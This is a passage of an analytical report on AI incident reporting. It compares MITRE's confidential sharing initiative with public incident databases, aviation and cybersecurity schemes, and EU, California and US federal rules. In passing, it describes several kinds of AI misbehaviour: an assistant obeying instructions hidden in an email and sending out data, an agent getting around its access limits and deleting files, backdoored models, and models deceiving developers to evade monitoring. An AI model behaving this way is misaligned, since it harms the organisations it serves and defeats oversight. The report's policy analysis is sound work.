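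The share of security incidents in the AI Incident Database is hard to determine. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses a language model to classify the entries, tagged about half as intentional. But these include deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people), which criminals use for fraud. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 296 deepfake incidents among the roughly 1,200 incidents in the database in autumn 2025. MITRE's initiative would exclude most of these as misuse. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses 14 themes, and its cyberattack theme could likewise include attacks carried out with AI.

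How quickly the public databases record an incident depends heavily on its type. In the data Abraham and colleagues used, the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, while the mean for self-driving cars was 170 days. A few very late reports can greatly raise a mean, so the difference in typical delays may be smaller. A security team could learn of a deepfake scam quickly from the press, but an article would rarely include the technical traces the team needs to search its own logs.

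Paeth and colleagues, who edit or study the AI Incident Database, say missing facts are a constant problem. Editors often can't find out which version of a model was involved, how the company had set it up or how many people it harmed. Several crashes involving the same model of car can look identical in the press even if they had different causes. The companies know more, so a confidential report could fill many of these gaps, except where their systems didn't keep the relevant logs.

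### Biases in the public data

A handful of people supply much of the AI Incident Database. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted 320 of the database's 657 incidents as of May 2024, or 49%. By June 2026, according to eDiscovery Today, the site credited 825 submissions to one of the four, lead editor Daniel Atherton, which is more than half the number of incidents. Having one experienced person do so much of the work probably makes the entries more consistent, but an increase in entries in a given month may reflect that person having more time.

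The reports came mainly from American and European media. The Guardian supplied the most (143), followed by The Verge (95) and The New York Times (94). An attack on an Indonesian bank would be much less likely to appear if only the local press covered it.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and disclose it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and accept it as within scope. If each filter let through half the events that reached it, only one in 64 would get through all six. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads online passes easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably doesn't, and neither does an attack on a model that a company uses only internally.

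Outsiders can at least examine these biases. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* charts how long incidents took to reach the news, which publications covered them and who submitted the reports. Agarwal and Nene could count the contributors because the data was open.

### Likely biases in the confidential data

Outsiders can't do the same for the initiative, but its design suggests what it would miss. Most of the collaborators MITRE has named are large companies with their own security teams. Schools, small firms and local authorities also use AI, often without anyone who would recognise an attack on it. If the reports come mainly from the collaborators, they will describe the systems that banks and technology companies run and the attackers who target them.

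Even these companies can report only the attacks they detect, and they may prefer to report the ones that failed. The database could then make attacks look less successful than they are.

The public databases have some of the opposite biases, because journalists prefer stories in which somebody was hurt or embarrassed. Reading them alongside the initiative's reports would therefore give a fuller picture. But both sources depend on someone noticing the attack, so if neither contained many cases of poisoned training data, such attacks might be rare or just hard to detect.

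### Why a count is not a rate

The people who would use incident data mostly want to know which dangers are growing. Mengesha and colleagues heard this consistently when they consulted 42 professionals in AI risk and safety. Abraham and colleagues explain why the number of incidents can't answer the question by itself. It depends on how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the systems (the *exposure*) and how likely they are to report harm. For attacks on AI systems, a simple version is:

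reports = number of systems × share attacked × share of attacks reported

In the invented example below, the number of reports doubles from one year to the next, for three different reasons.

| | Systems in use | Share attacked | Share of attacks reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Year 2, if companies deploy more systems | 4,000 | 1% | 50% | 20 |
| Year 2, if attacks become more common | 1,000 | 4% | 50% | 20 |
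| Year 2, if companies report more | 1,000 | 2% | 100% | 20 |

The risk to each system halves in the first version of year 2, doubles in the second and stays the same in the third. An analyst who sees only the 20 reports can't tell which of these happened, whether the reports came from newspapers or MITRE's form.

Knowing the exposure would help even if many attacks went unreported. In the first version of year 2, the analyst could divide the reports by the number of systems and find that the result had fallen from 1% to 0.5%. Both figures are half the true rate, because companies reported only half the attacks, but the analyst would correctly conclude that the rate had halved. This works only if the share of attacks reported stays about the same. Under a new reporting scheme, that share will probably rise as companies learn that the scheme exists.

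California's records of self-driving car collisions allow a rare check of a public database against better data. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were very weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

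The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid growth to rare and under control. The phases based on the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.062.

Poor press coverage probably explains only part of the mismatch. The database's series also includes incidents outside California and incidents involving cars that a human driver was supervising, while the state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would report. The paper also gives the period as 85 months, although its dates span only 74. The comparison is still good evidence that a news-based count can be a poor guide to trends, even for an industry that journalists follow closely.

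Exposure data, such as miles driven, may help interpret incident counts. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous cars. The decline was not statistically significant, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

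They had more success reading the individual reports. They picked out Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in June 2022 and the accident in October 2023 that led to Cruise's departure. They set aside the state's data for this exercise, but they already knew the industry's history, which makes turning points much easier to find. An expert reading MITRE's confidential reports might get similar insights from a few cases without calculating a rate.

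There is no equivalent of the mileage data for attacks on AI. MITRE could ask members once a year how many AI systems they run, how many they monitor for attacks and whether they had any incidents. That would give a rough incident rate for members, though not for anyone else. Confidential reporting alone wouldn't provide a rate. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA says reports to its voluntary aviation scheme can't show how often problems occur or provide a stable trend.

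### The case for openness

Outsiders can check a public database for duplicates, question how an incident was classified, or show that half the entries come from four people. Members of MITRE's initiative have to trust MITRE's judgment, and everyone else has to trust that the initiative is useful. Publishing annual totals would help outsiders judge its value, but they still couldn't check whether MITRE had described an attack correctly.

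Some research also requires knowing which companies were involved. *Whose Risks Count?* compared incidents with what the companies that supplied or used each system had disclosed about their AI risks. MITRE's reports couldn't have been used for this comparison because they are anonymised. MITRE could allow a few outside researchers to study the original reports under a confidentiality agreement, though submitters might object.

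Supporters of openness often cite aviation, but its example supports publishing good investigations more than publishing everything. As *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, US investigators publish detailed accident reports, and many people credit such shared records with much of the improvement in air safety. Those reports come from long investigations by specialists. A database of news articles is just as open but much less informative.

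The people an incident harms may have the strongest claim to know about it. Suppose attackers manipulate a hospital's AI system and some patients get wrong results. If the hospital tells only MITRE, other hospitals can protect themselves, but the patients may never learn why their treatment went wrong. One reply is that the initiative doesn't replace any legal duty to inform patients or regulators. If the hospital would otherwise have told nobody, a confidential report leaves the patients no worse off and may protect others. They are worse off only if the hospital would have gone public but decides that telling MITRE is enough. There is no evidence on how often that happens.

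An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* argues that when companies hide incidents, only the attackers know about them. This is a good argument against silence, but it is weaker against confidential sharing because that also informs other defenders. It still applies to defenders outside the trusted community, such as a small clinic that uses the same software as a member.

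### The case for confidentiality

The main argument for confidentiality is that the best-informed people won't speak publicly. McGregor, who founded an open database, writes that after eight years companies and governments haven't built up a network of shared incident data as he had hoped. He blames the law for much of the companies' reluctance. A victim suing for damages has to show harm, and the victim's lawyers would look for an honest internal account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor expects such cases to make companies even more cautious about recording harm from AI.

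This supports MITRE's decision to keep reports from the public, although a court may still be able to demand them. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements. A company that followed this advice might improve its products without telling MITRE or anyone else.

McGregor thinks security is the best place for governments to start. They have collected data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people see this as good for both companies and the public. Collecting evidence of harm that could increase powerful companies' liability is politically much harder. By the same reasoning, MITRE will probably find it easier to get reports of attacks, in which the company is a victim, than of accidents, in which it may be at fault.

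Confidentiality also protects systems with unfixed weaknesses. If a bank publishes how an attacker got its AI assistant to reveal account details, other criminals can try the same method on every bank with a similar assistant. A confidential warning gives those banks time to respond first. The usual reply is that security researchers already protect users without hiding the problem permanently, by telling the supplier privately and publishing once a fix is available.

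Waiting for a fix before publishing works less well when a weakness has no complete fix. A supplier can correct a faulty line of code, but it may only be able to reduce the chance that an assistant will obey instructions hidden in a document. If MITRE waited for a full solution, it might never publish. It could set a deadline, such as 90 days after warning its members, and then release an anonymised account even if some systems were still vulnerable. Small organisations outside the community would then get the warning late, and at the same time as any attackers who hadn't yet discovered the method.

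## What confidential reporting achieved in aviation and cybersecurity

In its October 2024 announcement, MITRE named two other information-sharing programmes it operates. ASIAS (Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing) pools confidential safety data from airlines, and CVE is the public list of software vulnerabilities. Only ASIAS relies on companies to share information they would rather keep private, so it is the better guide to whether the AI initiative can work.

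### ASIAS

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, launched ASIAS with the industry in 2007. Airlines, manufacturers and other operators take part voluntarily. According to ASIAS, participants still own their data and can't directly see one another's, and the programme's rules forbid punitive use of the data. MITRE does the analysis. Its programme manager, Ed Walsh, recalls that MITRE first had to win participants' trust by showing it could protect their data and keep it anonymous.

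Like the AI initiative, ASIAS collects written safety reports, but it also collects data from flight recorders, which log ordinary flights as well as dangerous ones. Analysts can therefore find problems that no pilot noticed and estimate how often they occur per flight. To do the same, the AI initiative would need companies to share activity logs from their AI systems, which may contain customers' questions and documents.

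*Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, a MITRE article by McCollum, describes a study of cockpit warnings about high ground. Pilots were getting alerts that seemed wrong or overcautious, and might have learned to ignore real ones. A pilot's report could show that an alert seemed wrong, but not why it had sounded. Analysts combined several sources of data and identified what was setting off the alerts when aircraft were not at risk. Other studies covered wing flaps in the wrong position on take-off and unintended departures from assigned routes. The resulting safety measures, all voluntary, included new airspace procedures, redesigned avionics and extra crew training.

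Between studies, an airline can also use an online portal to compare its own figures with an anonymous industry average and follow trends in known risks. This gives it a reason to stay in the programme even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

ASIAS began with four airlines. By its fifteenth anniversary it had 46, which covered more than 99% of US airline operations, and about 250 partners in all. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish, because the evidence is the list of studies and the changes they led to, with no estimate of how many accidents these prevented. The 83% fall in the risk of death in US commercial aviation cited in McCollum's article happened in the ten years before ASIAS existed, and Walsh credits it to an earlier partnership, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team.

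Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. *Flying* reports that data from the three years before showed more than 15,000 near misses between commercial planes and helicopters at the airport, 85 of them extremely close. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had not analysed the available data sufficiently or acted in time. According to FedScoop, the board also found that limited access to the data had made it harder for industry and government to see the danger. It is unclear whether any of the data came through ASIAS, but the case is a warning for MITRE. A database of AI incidents could also contain a clear pattern that nobody with the power to fix the problem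 has seen.

### Why CVE is a poor model

CVE gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability a number, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Researchers and software makers report the flaws, and MITRE and other authorised organisations assign the numbers. The list has grown to hundreds of thousands of entries since 1999. A company can look up known flaws in the products it uses and install the fixes.

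The CVE system depends on publication, because an entry would be useless without the product's name. An entry records a weakness, so there doesn't have to be a victim. An incident report does involve a victim, but it can still be useful without the victim's name. Software makers also have a commercial reason to cooperate with CVE, since they want customers to install the fix, and a bank has no similar reason to tell MITRE about a successful attack on its chatbot.

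Slides from a NIST workshop, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), make much the same distinction. They list confidential, de-identified reports among aviation's practices, and unique identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities among cybersecurity's. CVE's success is therefore better evidence for ATLAS than for the confidential initiative, because ATLAS's numbered techniques, like CVE's identifiers, give people a common name for something public.

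One practical lesson from CVE is that a large collection needs people to analyse it. NIST used to add context to CVE entries in general but now does so for only some. In an interview for Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, blamed a lack of staff and money. If MITRE's AI initiative attracted many reports, it would need enough analysts to check and anonymise them.

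### NASA's system for pilots, and its copy on the railways

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is closer to the AI initiative, because people report problems to it voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, calls it the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The FAA had NASA run it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identities from the reports, and the FAA can't use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design.

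Since 1975, ASRS has received more than two million reports, or roughly 115 a day, though that number alone doesn't prove that flying became safer. Wei and Heim cite research that found ASRS regularly warned the industry about hazards and uncovered information that no other source had.

Confidential reporting may have succeeded in aviation partly because pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. The same protection is available for the next mistake, so a pilot has as much reason to file a second report as a first. MITRE's offer of membership rewards only the first report. The reward also goes to the organisation rather than to the engineer who knows what happened, and who may need a manager's permission to tell anyone.

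The Federal Railroad Administration tried to repeat this success with a confidential system for close calls on the railways, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies (3%) joined, and some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. The percentage may understate the system's reach, since a few large railways could employ most of the workers. Even so, a trusted operator and the removal of names were evidently not enough to bring in most companies. This is a discouraging precedent for MITRE, whose initiative relies heavily on both.

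### Who contributes to threat sharing

In cybersecurity, the closest equivalents to MITRE's trusted community are FS-ISAC and the other ISACs (Information Sharing and Analysis Centers), each of which serves one sector. An ISAC's membership total is a poor measure of how much its members share, because some members only read what others send.

The federal Automated Indicator Sharing programme gives some idea of how lopsided the exchange can be. Participants connect a server to the government's and can both send and receive *indicators*, which are signs of an attack such as the address of a malicious website. The system takes little effort once it is running, yet it mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The report doesn't give the number of private contributors, and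 the programme is not an ISAC, so this example doesn't show what share of ISAC members contribute.

It does suggest that a sharing scheme can continue with few private contributions if someone else supplies the content. MITRE could do this to some extent by sending members its own analysis of public research, as it did with OpenClaw. Members would then have something to read while the scheme was new, but they could get most of it from ATLAS without joining.

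### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share information about cyber threats with one another and the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act protects companies from liability for sharing, including under antitrust law, and exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure requirements. Companies must remove personal information. The law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the act includes safeguards for legal privilege and on how regulators use the information.

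These protections could ease some worries a hospital operator might have about telling MITRE that attackers had stolen patient records through its AI system. If the report met the Act's conditions, a competitor couldn't portray the exchange as collusion, and the protection against disclosure might make it harder for a patient's lawyers to get the report from MITRE. But the Act protects only the sharing, so the patient could still sue over the stolen records, and the lawyers could ask for the hospital's own files.

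The Act is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and then renewed it until the end of September. President Trump signed that renewal on 3 February, and it applied retroactively to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), which was still the expiry date on 23 November (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*).

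Banks, utilities and other industries want the law extended to 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long extension. He wants any extension to include limits on government pressure on social media companies. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing while the law's future was uncertain, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That hesitation would affect MITRE's initiative more than an old ISAC, because the initiative still has to persuade companies to send their first report.

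### Attacks, accidents and the Act's definitions

The Act does not specifically address AI, so whether it covers an AI incident depends on general terms. It takes the main ones from another part of federal law, U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). There, a *cybersecurity threat* is an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm an information system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service doesn't count. A *security vulnerability* is any feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. Companies can share information that describes either, including the harm an incident caused.

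The table applies these definitions to four cases. A court might read them differently, especially in the middle two.

| Event | Likely coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant sends out company data | Yes | Someone made an unauthorised effort to get the data |
| An AI agent gets around its access limits and deletes files, with no attacker involved | Probably, at least for the weakness | An attacker could use the same gap in the limits |
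| A rival trains its own model on a chatbot's answers, breaking only the consumer terms | Probably not | The definition of a threat excludes this |
| A doctor uses a diagnostic AI for a disease outside its training, and treatment is delayed | Probably not | Nobody made an unauthorised effort, and no security control failed |

An accident with no attacker can therefore qualify if it exposes a security weakness. But the protection might not cover everything a useful report would contain, such as the instructions that led the agent to delete the files or the reason its owner gave it so much access. The doctor's case does not qualify because the AI system's weakness is medical. MITRE invites both kinds of report through the same form, so a submitter might wrongly assume that both have the same legal protection.

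Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but he wants Congress to add others, such as one for *distillation* attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. The current wording might not easily cover the copying of Claude's abilities that Anthropic reported. If those responsible also used stolen identities or broke into accounts, the exclusion for violations of consumer terms might not apply.

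### Checking the initiative against aviation

Five conditions plausibly explain why confidential reporting took hold in aviation. They appeared together, so the aviation record alone can't show which mattered most.

| Condition | Aviation | MITRE's AI initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Limits on the FAA's use of reports | No announced safe harbour; the 2015 Act may cover attacks |
| A duty or habit of reporting | Long-standing voluntary schemes, plus a duty to report certain accidents | Two years of informal sharing before the launch; few legal duties |
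| Independent operator | NASA for ASRS, MITRE for ASIAS | MITRE |
| Visible feedback | Industry averages, trends and hazard warnings | A dashboard in mock-up; any alerts are confidential |
| Many comparable events | Millions of flights on a limited range of aircraft | Unknown number of reports about very different systems |

MITRE's initiative most resembles aviation reporting in its independence, since MITRE doesn't regulate banks or hospitals or sell them AI. But the FAA funds ASIAS, according to NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), while the Center gets its funding from its members, including companies that sell AI and security products. A company reporting a flaw in a Microsoft product might reasonably ask what Microsoft would see, although members' money doesn't make MITRE biased.

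The initiative is much weaker on legal protection. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. Fewer might actually do so, but the survey suggests that a promise to remove names leaves many still worried about reports being used in court. Aviation is still adding protections. In October 2026, the FAA issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share, to encourage more reports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). MITRE would need Congress or regulators to grant this kind of protection because it can't do so itself.

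A duty to report could reveal incidents that companies would otherwise keep quiet about. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US regulator's main database of medical product problems came from device manufacturers that were legally required to file them. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Mengesha and colleagues describe existing duties to report AI incidents as narrow and fragmented, so MITRE can't yet rely on companies having already written a report for someone else.

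But a duty to report can also make companies more cautious about what they write down. Firms that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, Wei and Heim warn, and few schemes try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. If governments required companies to report serious AI incidents, MITRE's initiative might be more useful for near misses, which most such duties don't cover. Near misses are usually much more common than serious incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Other banks could learn as much from a thwarted attack on one bank's assistant as from a successful one, and the bank that was attacked would have less to fear from reporting it.

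Feedback is the condition MITRE could most easily improve by itself. The railway companies that left said they did so because they saw no results. If that was the reason, a monthly note telling members what MITRE had learned from their reports might increase participation more than another assurance of confidentiality.

### Where the comparison fails

Wei and Heim examined nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their examples are useful for comparing designs but can't show how often new systems fail. They also focused on harm that AI causes to people and their rights, leaving out attacks on AI systems, the initiative's main subject. MITRE has a stronger reason than ASRS to restrict who reads its reports, even after removing names,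 because the details of a security flaw can help attackers, while a report of a confusing cockpit alert helps almost no one do harm.

They doubt that aviation's voluntary schemes would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details of their models. Some aviation schemes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry, and on a close relationship between companies and a single regulator. An attack on an AI system may instead concern a banking regulator, a hospital regulator or no regulator at all. Cybersecurity reporting is already split among 22 federal agencies, which impose at least 45 requirements, some of them overlapping.

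AI systems are also less uniform than aircraft. Airlines that fly the same type of aircraft can compare how often their crews set the flaps wrongly, but two banks that use the same language model may give it different instructions, documents and permissions. An attack that steals customer files from one bank could therefore fail at the other. Turri writes more generally that an AI system's behaviour depends closely on its data, its components and where an organisation uses it. Retraining or an update can also change the system between reports.

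The difference is smaller for attacks on components that many companies share. A warning about ShadowRay, for example, would have been useful to nearly all of Ray's users, whatever they had built on it. MITRE could look for patterns first in reports about shared models, software libraries and agent tools, where a few similar reports may be enough to identify a common weakness. It would need far more reports, or much more detail in each, to compare failures that depend on how each company set up its system.

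Pesticides may be a better comparison than aviation for those failures. The US has many linked channels for reporting pesticide harm because farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and several government agencies each see part of it. Evidence of an AI incident can be just as scattered. The company using the system knows what it was for, the developer knows how the model works, and the customer may be the only one who knows that something went wrong. MITRE's form mainly reaches the company using the system.

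## Which other channels now carry AI incident reports

When MITRE announced its initiative in October 2024, few other channels dealt specifically with AI incidents. By December 2026 there were several more, though some were open only to AI developers and others were only proposals. The table lists the main ones as of early that month.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | Compulsory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
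| MITRE's initiative | Any organisation with an incident | MITRE, then the trusted community | No | Open |
| CISA's AI playbook | Companies that build, supply or use AI | CISA and its partners | No | Published January 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Other members | No | Operating |
| AI-ISAC | Varies between proposals | Members and US agencies | No | Proposed |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Organisations with an incident or near miss | An independently governed group | No | Proposed August 2026 |
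| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | The EU's AI Office | Yes | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers, and users in some cases | National authorities | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
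| US key practices of October 2026 | Organisations that train or test AI agents | Affected parties, government and the public | No | Published |

### Voluntary channels

The closest government counterpart to MITRE's initiative is CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025. It explains how companies can report attacks on AI systems, and weaknesses in them, through CISA's existing channels, and what the agency and its partners may do with the information. Companies can limit who sees a report by marking it with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red (only the people who receive it) to clear (anyone). MITRE hasn't said whether its submitters can set such limits. The playbook covers only cybersecurity, so it is little use to a hospital that wants to report an accident with no attacker.

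The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to FMF's slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members exchange information about weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at cyberattacks. A bank that uses a member's model can't join this exchange, although it might be the first to notice an attack.

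In the slides, FMF distinguishes *information sharing*, a continuing exchange in several directions, from *incident reporting*, a formal one-way notice to an authority within a set time. MITRE's initiative has features of both. Like incident reporting, it collects details of a particular event, but it is voluntary and is meant to inform other organisations.

The proposed AI-ISAC would be a sharing centre like those that banks and other industries already have. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for one led by the Department of Homeland Security to serve critical infrastructure, which includes banks and hospitals. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend one under the same department, but for a narrower exchange between the developers of the most advanced models and national security agencies. They are mainly concerned with attackers who secretly alter a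 model during training, for instance to make it write insecure code when it recognises an American customer. Intelligence agencies may know who is attempting this, and developers can look for traces in their data. This narrower exchange would do little for a hospital operator, while the White House's version would compete directly with MITRE for reports. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still treated an AI-ISAC as something to create.

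The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal most like MITRE's initiative. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations centred on NVIDIA, announced it on 4 August 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the backers want confidential reporting of AI security incidents and near misses that emphasises learning rather than blame. They have published a draft and invited others to help develop it.

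The draft also addresses some questions that MITRE has left open. Affected organisations would get timely notice, and no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules based on what it learned, so non-members would see some results too. These are only intentions so far, and MITRE's plans also looked promising in 2024, so the draft alone doesn't show that SAFE will achieve them.

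The Linux Foundation, which is involved in the proposal, justified it by writing that there was "no broadly adopted community framework for confidentially sharing AI operational failures". MITRE's website had been open for almost two years by then. The foundation may not have known about it, or may have thought that too few organisations used it. Either would be discouraging for MITRE, though people proposing a new scheme have a reason to describe the gap as large.

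Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that existing ways of disclosing vulnerabilities don't suit AI agents, because an agent that uses access it shouldn't have may leave nothing to patch. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes stories about agents that tested a boundary and failed to cross it. Companies could already report a near miss as an accident on MITRE's form, but a failed attempt by a company's own agent may not resemble any ATLAS technique.

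### Legal duties to report

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One applies to developers of general-purpose AI models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable models. Since August 2025, these developers have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, which sets deadlines for a first report: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

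The Act's other duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use to score loan applicants or select staff. The supplier must tell a national authority when a system causes a death, seriously damages health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A bank that uses such a system and discovers a serious incident must tell the supplier first and then the authorities. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

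California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

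- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's law exempts these reports from public records requests and requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. MITRE hasn't published a similar overview for its initiative. California may receive very few reports, though, because the law's definitions are so narrow. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027.

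None of these laws replaces the initiative's main function. The duties now in force bind AI developers, while MITRE also wants reports from banks, hospitals and other companies that use AI. A thwarted attack causes none of the harms in the EU's definition, so reporting most near misses would remain voluntary even after 2027. But a European bank may become more cautious about reporting voluntarily once it also has to prepare compulsory reports.

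### US government work since 2024

The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a bill that Christina Liaghati welcomed when the initiative started, lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025. It would not have required companies to report anything.

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incident management for developers, incident responders, infrastructure operators and others. Raunak and Cihon used it to announce work on updating NIST's cybersecurity guidance to deal with attacks on AI and on writing recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Their list of existing resources includes ATLAS but not MITRE's incident sharing initiative, even though two MITRE experts were on the programme. Little can be inferred from the omission, because the list consists mainly of guidance and standards. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than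 400 people took part and names incident information sharing as an area for future work.

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which recent US government documents use where others say AI. The NIST centre behind the workshop was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in May and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October. NSA (2026) likewise refers to its Super Intelligence Security Center. The documents still cover AI that is not superintelligent. An "SI agent" in the October guidance is a generative model with software that lets it use tools and act towards a goal, which describes many agents companies already use.

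That guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents and let them work for long periods with little supervision. The last three deal with reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want developers to set up a channel for receiving incident reports from outsiders, which is useful if a victim notices the damage first.

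In the guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA introduce the *SI control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. They distinguish this kind of incident, which the AI system causes, from a cybersecurity incident, which targets an information system. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative, or only a control incident, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. The agencies count an event that could easily have become a control incident as a near miss.

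Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices are written for developers, which supports this criticism. A company attacked by an escaped agent has to hope that the developer notices, works out whom the agent harmed and follows voluntary advice to tell them.

A presidential AI task force met on 12 November and heard about progress towards national reporting standards for AI developers, according to THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). It also considered how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. That fear is one of the main reasons a bank might not report to MITRE, but the task force announced no rule or legal protection.

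CISA has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' concern that this absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators, the companies CISA knows best. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes recent failures during AI tests to badly secured test environments and suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents.

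### The break-in at Hugging Face

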